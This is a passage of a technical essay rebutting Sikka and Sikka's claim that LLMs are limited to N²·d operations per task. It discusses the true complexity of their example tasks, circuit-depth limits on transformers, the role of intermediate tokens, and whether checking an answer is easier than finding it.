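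The lower bound must be an actual number of operations for inputs of that size, counted in the same kind of operation as the total. It must also hold for methods that start with stored results, because training may already have put part of the work into the model's weights. A lower bound based on the length of the answer easily meets these conditions, since the model has to write out every token. In this form, the argument applies equally to a laptop or a person with a pencil, and only the total differs.

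One of the Sikkas' prompts orders the LLM to perform X floating-point operations, where X is more than the LLM performs in producing its response. For Llama-3.2-3B, X could be ten quadrillion, well above the maximum of 3.8 quadrillion for a full context window. The model cannot do this by itself, and the argument doesn't need a lower-bound proof, big-O notation or the hierarchy theorem.

It works because the prompt makes the operations themselves the task. People usually want a result, and there may be a shorter way to get it. It is also unclear why every reply to such a prompt would be a hallucination in the ordinary sense, since a reply that the model cannot perform so many operations would be true. An agent could also carry out the instruction by writing a few lines of code, which a computer that performs 100 billion operations a second would finish running in about 28 hours.

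## The example tasks and what they really cost

Whether a task exceeds the paper's ceiling of N² · d operations depends on the least work the task requires and how long a prompt must be to state it. For most of their examples, Sikka and Sikka give the running time of one well-known method and say little about the prompt except that N is larger than n. No LLM can finish their first example, listing strings, once the strings are long enough, but this is because the list is too long to write. Matrix multiplication and shortest paths stay under the ceiling at any size if the prompt contains the whole input. The Sikkas' strongest example is a problem about Petri nets, which they mention only in passing.

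### Listing strings and counting them

The first task is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are n^k such strings, so with two tokens and k = 20, any machine has to write 1,048,576 entries.

Sikka and Sikka compare n^k with N² · d. For a request of 30 tokens and a model as wide as Llama-3.2-3B, the limit N² · d is about 2.8 million operations, which is more than the roughly one million strings to be listed. By the paper's own measure, the model should be able to do this task. It can't, because a million strings of 20 tokens take up about 21 million tokens, and even a million-token context window holds only a small part of that. If each string also needs a separator token, a complete list fits in Llama-3.2-3B's window up to k = 13 and in a million-token window up to k = 15.

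The work per token is small. If the model lists the strings in counting order, each one differs from the previous one in about two places on average. A reply of 21 million tokens would involve 21 million times the ceiling, at the Sikkas' own figure of N² · d operations per token. The Sikkas object that picking the most likely next token is not the same as carrying out the enumeration. But a text that contains every string exactly once is a correct enumeration, however the model picked the tokens.

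With k = 20, a person who wrote one string per second would need 12 days without a break. An agent that can run code can do the task easily, because a short program can save the whole list to a file of about 22 megabytes in seconds. With k = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a computer that wrote a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. The Sikkas are right that an LLM must fail at that size, but any other system must fail too.

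The Sikkas are wrong to extend the claim to "any variant" of the task. Their example is counting the sentences of length k that n tokens allow. If every string counts as a sentence, the answer is n^k, which can be computed without listing the strings. Computing 2²⁰ takes five multiplications. Squaring 2 four times gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and multiplying the last number by 16 gives 1,048,576. Computing 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, takes eight multiplications.

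Two more of the Sikkas' examples are similar to the listing task. A set of 20 items has 1,048,576 subsets, so enumerating them takes as many lines as the list of strings. Some database joins, which combine the rows of several tables, also produce very long results. Joining three tables of n rows each without any condition gives n³ rows. In both cases, answering a question about the result, such as how many entries it has, can take far less computation than producing the result. The Sikkas also mention fluid dynamics, but they give neither a size n nor a minimum amount of computation for it, so it can't be compared with the ceiling.

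### Multiplying matrices

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Each combination takes n multiplications and gives one entry of the product. The product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications.

Sikka and Sikka call this the "naive" algorithm, which suggests that they know of others. But they then mention "countless other tasks" whose minimum complexity is cubic or higher, as if n³ were also the minimum for this one. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is not. He split each matrix into four blocks. Multiplying the matrices block by block normally takes eight block products, and he found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. The same method works on the blocks, then on the blocks within them, and so on. For n = 1,024, one can halve the matrices ten times, which reduces the number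 of multiplications from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million).

Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Bill Gasarch traces the best upper limits on the exponent in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990, and further work had lowered the limit only to 2.3713 by 2024. In August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.371177. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains that the researchers used AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent, to design a better way of solving the optimisation problem behind the 2024 record.

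Then the exponent fell to 9/4, or 2.25, in one step. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, one of more than a hundred papers in the October index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). It showed that methods approaching this exponent exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, did so a few weeks later. His starting point is a way to obtain c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, by combining the inputs so that unwanted terms cancel and a further product fits into the space this leaves. From this he builds matrix methods with exponents as close as one likes to

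(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is better than DeepMind's record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. It applies to arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Any such circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, no matter how many additions it uses. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction.

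Earlier lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem. So when Sikka and Sikka posted their paper, nobody could prove that matrix multiplication takes substantially more than n² steps, let alone n³.

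Even the new bound doesn't cover methods that operate directly on the bits computers use to store numbers, and such methods might take less work. Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved a lower bound for Boolean circuits, which work this way, although he expects the same bound to hold.

Little changes for people who multiply matrices. At n = 1,000, the lower bound is about 2.8 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method, but no practical algorithm comes near it. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants that big-O notation omits are enormous. The smaller exponent therefore helps only with matrices far larger than anyone uses.

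### Why the prompt's length matters

The exact exponent makes no difference to the Sikkas' argument, because even the schoolbook method stays below their ceiling. As the previous section showed, a prompt that writes out two n-by-n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so the ceiling is at least 4n⁴ · d. This is 4nd times n³, and the ratio grows with n. For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. With that many tokens and the width of Llama-3.2-3B, the ceiling is about 1.2 trillion operations, while the schoolbook method needs a million multiplications and about as many additions.

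If the prompt's length N is 2n², then n³ equals (N/2)^1.5, so the work grows more slowly than N². The Sikkas obscure the difference between n and N when they write the minimum complexity of their other tasks as O(N³), since elsewhere they use N for the length of the prompt. A task that needed N³ steps would exceed N² · d once N was larger than d, but matrix multiplication needs at most n³ steps, and n is only about the square root of N.

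Sikka and Sikka could reply that a short formula can define the matrices, so they need not be in the prompt. For example, each entry could be one plus the product of its row and column numbers. Then N stays small however large n is, and n³ can exceed the ceiling. But the model still has to write the n² entries of the product, and each takes at least one run of the network. Computing an entry takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. On a short text, Llama-3.2-3B performs about 6.4 billion operations per new token, which by that count is enough for n of about 3 billion. The model's output would fill its context window at about n = 360. If the matrices are in a file instead, an agent can have a program multiply them. An LLM may well make mistakes when it multiplies the matrices itself, but not because it performs too few operations.

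Sikka and Sikka also write that an LLM will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and two square matrices of that dimension would contain about 33 billion numbers. Written out, they would fill the model's context window about 250,000 times. The model would fail because the prompt would not fit, but N² · d for that prompt would still be about 1.6 billion times n³.

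The ceiling doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, and Sikka and Sikka give no reason for the condition. They use n for the vocabulary size early in the paper and for a matrix dimension later, so they may have confused the two.

### Shortest paths between all pairs

The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places. It starts with the direct connections, then allows routes through the first place, then also through the second, and so on. Each time, it checks for all n² pairs whether a detour through the new place is shorter than the best route so far. After n rounds it has made n³ checks. Sikka and Sikka count this among their tasks of cubic or higher minimum complexity.

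In July 2025 most theorists would have agreed with the Sikkas about the exponent. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written about two years earlier that called it "widely believed" that no method could bring the exponent below three. Many people had tried and failed to find one. Theorists also knew of 15 to 20 equivalent problems, so a faster method for any of them would have sped up all the others, but nobody had found one. The belief had never been proved, and Gasarch published the note because it had just turned out to be false.

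*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a shortest-path algorithm that takes O(n^2.9995) steps when the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The algorithm relies on a fast way to compute chosen entries in the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, without computing the whole product. Researchers had already shown how to convert shortest-path problems into this matrix problem, which they took as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. When Claude found a fast method for the matrix problem, the same conversion gave a fast method for shortest paths.

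Improvements followed within days. Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, lowered the exponent to 2.9964 with a simpler algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had needed random choices to handle distances that can be any real numbers. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) showed how to avoid them in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, reached about 2.993 for such distances. That would save about 10% on a network of a million places if constants could be ignored, but they can't, and the algorithm uses its fast routine only for extremely large inputs.

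A narrower version of the Sikkas' claim is true. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a 1970 proof that an algorithm needs n³ operations if it follows a fixed sequence of steps that only add distances or take the smaller of two. Floyd–Warshall works this way, so it is the best method of its kind. The new algorithms avoid this limit by also multiplying matrices of whole numbers.

Even the cubic method, Floyd–Warshall, fits under the ceiling, again because the prompt is so long. If every place connects directly to every other, with distances that may differ by direction, the prompt has to state n(n − 1) distances, which takes at least 9,900 tokens for 100 places. At the width of Llama-3.2-3B, the ceiling is then about 300 billion operations, while Floyd–Warshall needs a million checks.

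Road maps are a better example for the Sikkas, because most places connect directly to only a few others. Suppose there are twice as many roads as places and each road takes three tokens, two for its ends and one for its length. Then N is 6n, and at the same width the ceiling is about 110,600n². Floyd–Warshall would exceed this ceiling on a map with more than about 110,600 places. The prompt would have over 660,000 tokens, too long for Llama-3.2-3B but not for a model with a million-token window.

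Instead of using Floyd–Warshall on such a map, one can find the shortest routes from one place to all others and repeat this for every starting place. For two-way roads, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives a method that takes expected time O(m + n log log log n) per starting place, where m is the number of roads. The triple logarithm of 110,600 is about 2, so with m = 2n, all the starting places together take about 4n² steps, ignoring constants, which is far below the ceiling.

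### Petri nets and the Ackermann function

To overcome the problems of prompt length and answer length, the Sikkas need a task with a short question and a short answer that provably takes a great deal of computation. One of their examples, "Petri Net reachability", has all three properties. They mention it in a parenthesis, as a problem to which the Ackermann function is relevant.

A Petri net models a process in which events use up some items and produce others. In a workshop with a bin for each kind of part, for example, one event might remove two screws and a plate and add a bracket, while another removes a bracket and adds four screws. An event can happen only if the bins contain the parts it removes. The reachability problem is to decide whether some sequence of events leads from given starting contents to exactly a given target. This is hard because the numbers in the bins may have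 to become enormous before they come down again.

The Ackermann function describes how enormous. In its usual form it takes two numbers and follows three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The last two rules apply when m is above zero, and the third also requires n to be above zero. Each increase in m repeats the operation of the level below. A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3, which is already exponential. A(4, 1) is 65,533, A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the number of digits in A(4, 3) is a number with more than 19,000 digits. Writing out the function's values therefore soon becomes impossible, for the same reason that listing strings does. Reachability is a stronger example because its answer is a single word.

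In 2021 Jérôme Leroux, and independently Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved that the worst-case time needed to solve reachability grows like the Ackermann function. Sikka and Sikka cite a 2011 paper in which Leroux instead proved that a program can always settle the question eventually.

The 2021 result also shows how to apply the time hierarchy theorem to a natural problem, a step missing from the proof of Theorem 1. Any problem that a computer can solve within Ackermann-like time translates into a reachability question about a Petri net. This includes the artificial problems that the hierarchy theorem shows to be hard, so reachability must be at least roughly as hard. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the Ackermann function outgrows N² · d and every fixed power of N.

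The bound applies to every computer, so neither an LLM nor an agent that runs programs can answer all reachability questions correctly. But the bound does not apply to every net. A net with 20 bins that each hold at most one item has at most 1,048,576 states, and a program can search them all. A model may also answer many harder questions correctly, because the proof only rules out a practical method that is right every time.

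The table compares these costs with the paper's ceiling, assuming that the prompt writes out all the matrices or distances.

| Task | Cost according to Sikka and Sikka | Best known cost | Does it exceed the paper's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all strings of length k from n tokens | n^k | About k · n^k, the length of the list | Yes for large k, but the reply runs out of room first |
| Count those strings | Same as listing them | At most about 2 log₂ k multiplications | No |
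| Multiply two n-by-n matrices | n³ | n³ by the schoolbook method, close to n^2.25 in theory | No, at any size |
| Find shortest paths between all pairs of n places | n³ | n³ by Floyd–Warshall, about n^2.993 in theory | No, at any size |
| Decide reachability in a Petri net | Faster than exponential growth | Growth like the Ackermann function, also a proven minimum | Yes in the worst case, for any computer |

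## What one pass can compute and what intermediate tokens add

A transformer performs billions of operations in a single pass, but it has to work through them layer by layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and each layer starts from the results of the one before. A longer prompt adds arithmetic within each layer but doesn't add layers. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the model can therefore run out of layers long before it runs out of operations. Theorists have proved several limits on a single pass that are stricter than the Sikkas' operation count. Most of them no longer apply once the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back.

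### Shallow circuits

Theorists study this kind of limit with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns input bits (zeros and ones) into one output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

A threshold gate adds or subtracts each of its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set number. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

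Such circuits can solve some problems that seem to require many steps in sequence. One example is parity, which is whether a string such as 10110101 contains an odd number of ones. Checking the string bit by bit takes eight steps, each depending on the one before, but a threshold circuit needs only two levels. The first level has eight gates, which test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. This string has five, so the first five gates output 1 and the other three output 0. The last gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The total is always 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. For a thousand bits, the circuit needs 1,001 gates but still only two levels.

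Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Each layer adds, multiplies, divides and compares numbers, and computes exponentials, which a circuit can approximate closely enough. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of this. They can also add a long list of numbers at once, as self-attention requires when it sums over all tokens. A fixed number of layers can therefore be converted into a circuit of fixed depth. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results on transformers without intermediate tokens place them inside TC0.

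The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For a text of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Real models store most numbers in 16 bits or fewer, whatever the input's length, so the assumption allows more precision than they typically use. The proof still needs some limit, because a single number with unlimited digits could hold an entire text.

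Showing that a task is too hard for one pass requires a proof that it lies outside TC0, and this is the weakest part of the theory. Suppose a prompt lists a long series of rearrangements of five cups in a row, and the task is to give their final order. In 1989 David Barrington showed that this is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0. Most theorists expect NC1 to be larger than TC0, in which case no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups through every series in one pass. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger, and *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026), which tests networks on this task, still states the limit with the condition "unless TC0 = NC1".

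Theorists are far from removing the condition. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem, with none known even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long considered a major step towards such bounds. The proof concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the result doesn't separate the corresponding Boolean classes.

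Some limits on one pass don't depend on any unproved assumption. A computer can work out the output of such a circuit using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, if it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. The space hierarchy theorem, the counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem for memory, shows that some problems need far more memory. One is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. No transformer of fixed depth can therefore judge every such position correctly in a single pass. The Sikkas wanted this kind of statement about a natural task, but it follows from the transformer's depth and memory, not from N² · d.

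### Combining two facts

Function composition, which means applying one relation to the result of another, is a much simpler task than Hex, but a single layer can still fail at it. Finding someone's grandparent in a genealogy, for example, requires looking up the person's parent and then that parent's parent. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that one layer can't do this reliably if the genealogy is large enough.

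The proof is easier to follow with an example that uses two different relations. Suppose a prompt gives the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to produce the answer at the token "John". It adds up contributions from all the other tokens, weighting each one by comparing it with "John". The weights can't depend on who John's mother is, because the layer has not yet looked her up. So the layer condenses the whole list of professions into a few sums before it can pick out hers.

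A layer divides its comparisons among parallel units called heads. If each of h heads produces k numbers of p bits, the list of professions can contribute at most h(k + 1)p bits to the layer's sums, where the extra 1 is for the total of the weights. But if each of n women can have any of n professions, it takes n · log₂ n bits to specify the list. If the sums have fewer bits than this, at least two different lists must produce the same sums. These lists differ for at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, the layer gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one.

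Each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads that produce 128 numbers each, and Peng and colleagues' proof counts one more number per head. At 16 bits per number, the total is 49,536 bits, which is too few once n reaches 4,125. They also give a minimum error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions. For a layer of this size and n = 10,000, it is about 21%.

However, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so an early layer can fetch "Helen" as John's mother and a later one can compare "Helen" with the list of professions. Peng and colleagues' composition theorem covers only one layer. They suspect that models with many layers have the same weakness, and they give examples of chatbots failing on small cases. A separate result in the paper applies to any number of layers, but it depends on an unproved conjecture about memory. It concerns elementary computations needed for multiplying long numbers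 and solving logic puzzles.

Chen and colleagues later found a bound for several layers that needs no conjecture. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), they showed that a transformer with L layers can't solve a composition task whose chain of functions grows with L if h · k · p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For a layer of Llama-3.2-3B, h · k · p is 49,152. With one such layer, the prompt would need at least 49,152¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁵, to meet this condition. With 28 layers, the required length is a number with about 2 × 10³⁴ digits. The theorem is an advance because it proves that adding a fixed number of layers never removes the problem entirely, but for models of this size it applies only to prompts far too long for anyone to write.

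### Writing down each step

A model that writes intermediate tokens doesn't have to fit a long calculation into its layers. The table follows five cups, A to E, through six swaps.

| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E D C A B |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
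| 6 | 1 and 3 | D C E B A |

To write a row, the model must find the previous row and the next swap in the list, then copy the five letters with two of them exchanged. This is equally easy in row 6 and row 1,000. A model could probably handle six swaps in its layers alone, but for a thousand swaps it would need a shortcut that most theorists believe doesn't exist. If it writes every row, it needs a thousand rows of perhaps ten tokens each, which current reasoning models can produce.

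The same idea works for any computer program, which theorists prove by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's internal state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction it moved. To write the next token, the transformer needs the symbol now under the machine's reading head. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then uses self-attention to find the machine's last visit to that position and retrieve the symbol written there. If the machine has never been there, the transformer retrieves the symbol from the original input. Finally, it applies the machine's fixed rules, which are stored in the weights as a small table. Every step uses the same few layers.

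Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of intermediate tokens. The table summarises their results, and the last row adds universality.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and only problems that need memory in proportion to log n |
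| About n | Among others, all problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once, such as the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Every problem that any computer can solve |

Polynomial time means a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The match in the fourth row is exact because Turing machines can also simulate transformers, and they do so in polynomial time when the number of tokens is polynomial in the input's length. Multiplying matrices and finding shortest paths both take polynomial time, so a transformer that can write enough tokens can do both.

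The results hold under slightly different assumptions too. In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that transformers of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if they write out the steps. Without the steps, the model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that transformers with T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can, even if they store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. The transformers' width does have to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

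The last row of the table goes back to work by Pérez and colleagues. As Le and colleagues summarize it, that work showed that transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can, given enough intermediate steps. The proof allows numbers with unlimited digits. Schuurmans and colleagues (2024) instead used an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into 2,027 simple rules for reading a few symbols at the front of a text and adding a few at the end. They then wrote a single prompt that got the model to apply every rule correctly. The text can grow far beyond the context window, because the model needs to see only a small part of it at a time.

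### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Most of these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training a model on examples may never find them. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) addresses both existence and training for a simple prediction method, in which the K most similar known examples vote on the label of a new one. A one-layer transformer can do this directly for K = 1, but the same mechanism fails for K = 3 and larger odd values. If the transformer first writes K − 1 intermediate tokens, weights exist that solve the problem. The paper also proves the harder result that the transformer learns to do this through training.

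For many other tasks, researchers have only experiments. *The Lagrangian Brain* reports training transformers with two and six layers to follow rearrangements of five objects. It also tested a looped transformer, which ran its layers again for every eight symbols of input. None was right on more than 14.4% of strings of length 40, a length within the training range. This fits the conjecture about TC0, but on parity and other tasks that small threshold circuits can solve, the transformers were right on at most three in a thousand strings longer than those in training. The two-level circuit for parity works at any length, so TC0 can't explain that failure. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, stayed exact on these easier tasks.

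In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained from scratch on problems like the five cups were right every time, at every input length tested, when they wrote intermediate tokens. When the researchers erased those tokens before the model answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They also erased the intermediate text of openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much these models rely on their intermediate text. It doesn't show that every model would have to, because nobody knows how well a transformer could do on those problems without writing.

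*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites an analysis of more than 100 papers and 20 datasets in which intermediate tokens helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning and made little or no difference elsewhere. This roughly fits the theory, since recalling a fact takes few steps that depend on each other.

### Can a single step be too hard?

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the computational limit of a single pass, because one reasoning step may need more computation than a pass can perform and because token budgets are too small.

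A limit on each step restricts the whole calculation only if some step can't be broken into smaller ones. The theorems on intermediate tokens prove what Wayne's comparison with a processor suggested, because when a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the individual steps don't get harder, no matter how hard the overall problem is.

Matrix multiplication, one of the Sikkas' own examples, is easy to split into small steps. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications and 900 additions. If the numbers have many digits, one can split each multiplication again into single-digit products and carries, so no step has to be harder than multiplying two digits.

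Sikka and Sikka could answer that an actual LLM is not an idealised transformer with weights chosen for the purpose. It may attempt too much in one step, or not know a method for dividing the task. Both happen, but they depend on what the model has learned, not on a limit of N² · d operations. The experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro is also evidence against this answer, because the 2,027 rules are enough to run any program and an ordinary trained model got all of them right. A program in that system may take an enormous number of steps, but none of them is too complex for the model.

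The objection about steps holds if the model can't write anything before its answer. A developer who sets the reasoning budget to zero and asks for one word gets the result of a single pass, with the limits of a fixed number of layers. A long preamble doesn't help either unless it carries the calculation forward. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if intermediate text raises accuracy above what is possible without it, no shallow computation could have written that text, even approximately. The tokens have to build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input. They don't have to be readable to a person or accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

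### How many tokens a task takes

The Sikkas' point about token budgets is much stronger. If each operation takes five tokens to write out, a model that multiplies two 10-by-10 matrices by the schoolbook method writes about 9,500 tokens. Multiplying two 50-by-50 matrices requires 247,500 operations, or more than 1.2 million tokens. That exceeds a million-token context window, although a laptop does the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second. The Sikkas also cite an experiment by Apple researchers with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

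These figures describe one way of writing out the work, and a model may be able to do several operations per token. Showing that a budget is too small for every possible way requires a lower bound on tokens, such as the minimum of about n^1.5 tokens for the hardest problems with n³ steps. In general, if a problem requires T steps on a Turing machine and T is much larger than n², a transformer needs at least about the square root of T tokens, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A problem that requires 2ⁿ steps therefore needs at least about 2^(n/2) tokens, which is about a million for n = 40 and a billion for n = 60. Every two additional units of input double this minimum, so a larger context window only slightly increases the input size at which the model fails.

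For problems in polynomial time, the known lower bounds are more modest. Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with hard attention, a simplified form in which each head picks out one token instead of mixing many. They proved that even parity requires intermediate tokens roughly in proportion to the number of bits, which is a small number of tokens for a thousand bits. A single layer can plausibly solve one composition, such as finding a grandparent, with a short intermediate text, but Peng and colleagues proved that it needs far more tokens for a long chain of compositions.

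*Ceiling of a Task* also tested openly available reasoning models on a version of its small-transformer problem written in words. When the length of the intermediate text was limited, the text helped less and less as the input grew. This supports the Sikkas' argument, since any fixed limit will be too small for a long enough input.

How soon that happens depends on the task and on how much the developer lets the model write. Tracking the cups through 10,000 swaps takes perhaps 100,000 tokens, which fits in many current context windows, but a problem that needs exponential time can exceed any window even if its input is only a few lines long.

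### Replies that no prompt can produce

Even with unlimited time, a model that always picks its highest-scoring token cannot produce every possible reply from prompts of a given length, because each prompt leads to exactly one reply. Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256 times as many 18-token strings as 17-token prompts. At most one in 128,256 of those strings can begin a reply to a 17-token prompt.

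Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) went much further in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, replacing the tokens in the prompt with arbitrary lists of d numbers, which allows far more prompts than real text does. But a computer stores each number with limited precision, so the model can tell only a limited number of prompts apart. The maximum length at which the model can still produce every string therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, d is 3,072, so if each number has 16 bits, each position in the prompt has 49,152 bits. A token of output represents about 17 bits, so each position can account for at most about 2,900 tokens of arbitrary output.

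Longer prompts do not remove the limit. Self-attention takes weighted averages, and an average over a very long text has only a limited number of distinguishable values. Meyer and colleagues prove that for every transformer, almost all strings above a certain length are unreachable, whatever the prompt. Even a model that picks tokens at random according to their scores can't produce an unreachable string with a probability above 50%. In tests on models of various designs and sizes, the calculated maximum was within a factor of ten of what the models achieved.

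This is compatible with the theorems that transformers can compute anything, because the assumptions differ. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers increase slowly as the text gets longer, while Meyer and colleagues keep it fixed. In the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model processes only a short stretch of text at a time, so its numbers never have to represent the whole text.

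The result gives Sikka and Sikka a limit that holds for any amount of reasoning, but the limit has little to do with how hard a task is. The unreachable strings are nearly all long and random, while a problem that would take a computer a thousand years to solve may have a short answer, such as "yes". Meyer and colleagues use their theorem to explain why models suddenly fail at copying sequences beyond a certain length. Copying is one of the easiest tasks, since it takes one step per token, far below the N² · d ceiling.

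## Whether checking an answer is as hard as finding it

Sikka and Sikka argue that asking a second LLM to check the first one's answer fails on hard tasks. They imagine an agent A1 that has to solve a problem of n³ steps or more, and an agent A2 that has to check the solution. A2 also runs on an LLM, so the Sikkas' ceiling of N² · d operations applies to it too. They write that any checking procedure would "in general" also need at least n³ steps, and conclude that A2 can't check the solution accurately.

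In a corollary to Theorem 1, Sikka and Sikka conclude only that LLMs cannot check the results of some tasks, which is true. But they also write that agents' attempts to verify each other's work "will in general not work", because verification is "often harder than the task itself". For many tasks, checking is far easier than solving, and if a task has a single right answer, checking can't be much harder, because the checker can solve the task again and compare.

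Wayne also objected to this step, calling it a standard confusion of solving time with verification time. A problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check.

### Certificates

Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and even a network of 1,000 people has more than 10²⁶³ such groups. But given a list of 300 names, anyone can check whether they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

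The list is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quicker to check than to find. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most theorists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it, so nobody has proved that finding the 300 friends must take much longer than checking them. A2 doesn't need that proof, only a quick check, and 44,850 lookups are quick whether or not P equals NP.

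If A1 instead reports that no such group exists, it has no obvious list to give the checker. Theorists know of no kind of short certificate that would prove every correct "no" to this question. A checker given only a "no" has to solve the whole problem again, so the Sikkas' argument has some force for such answers.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

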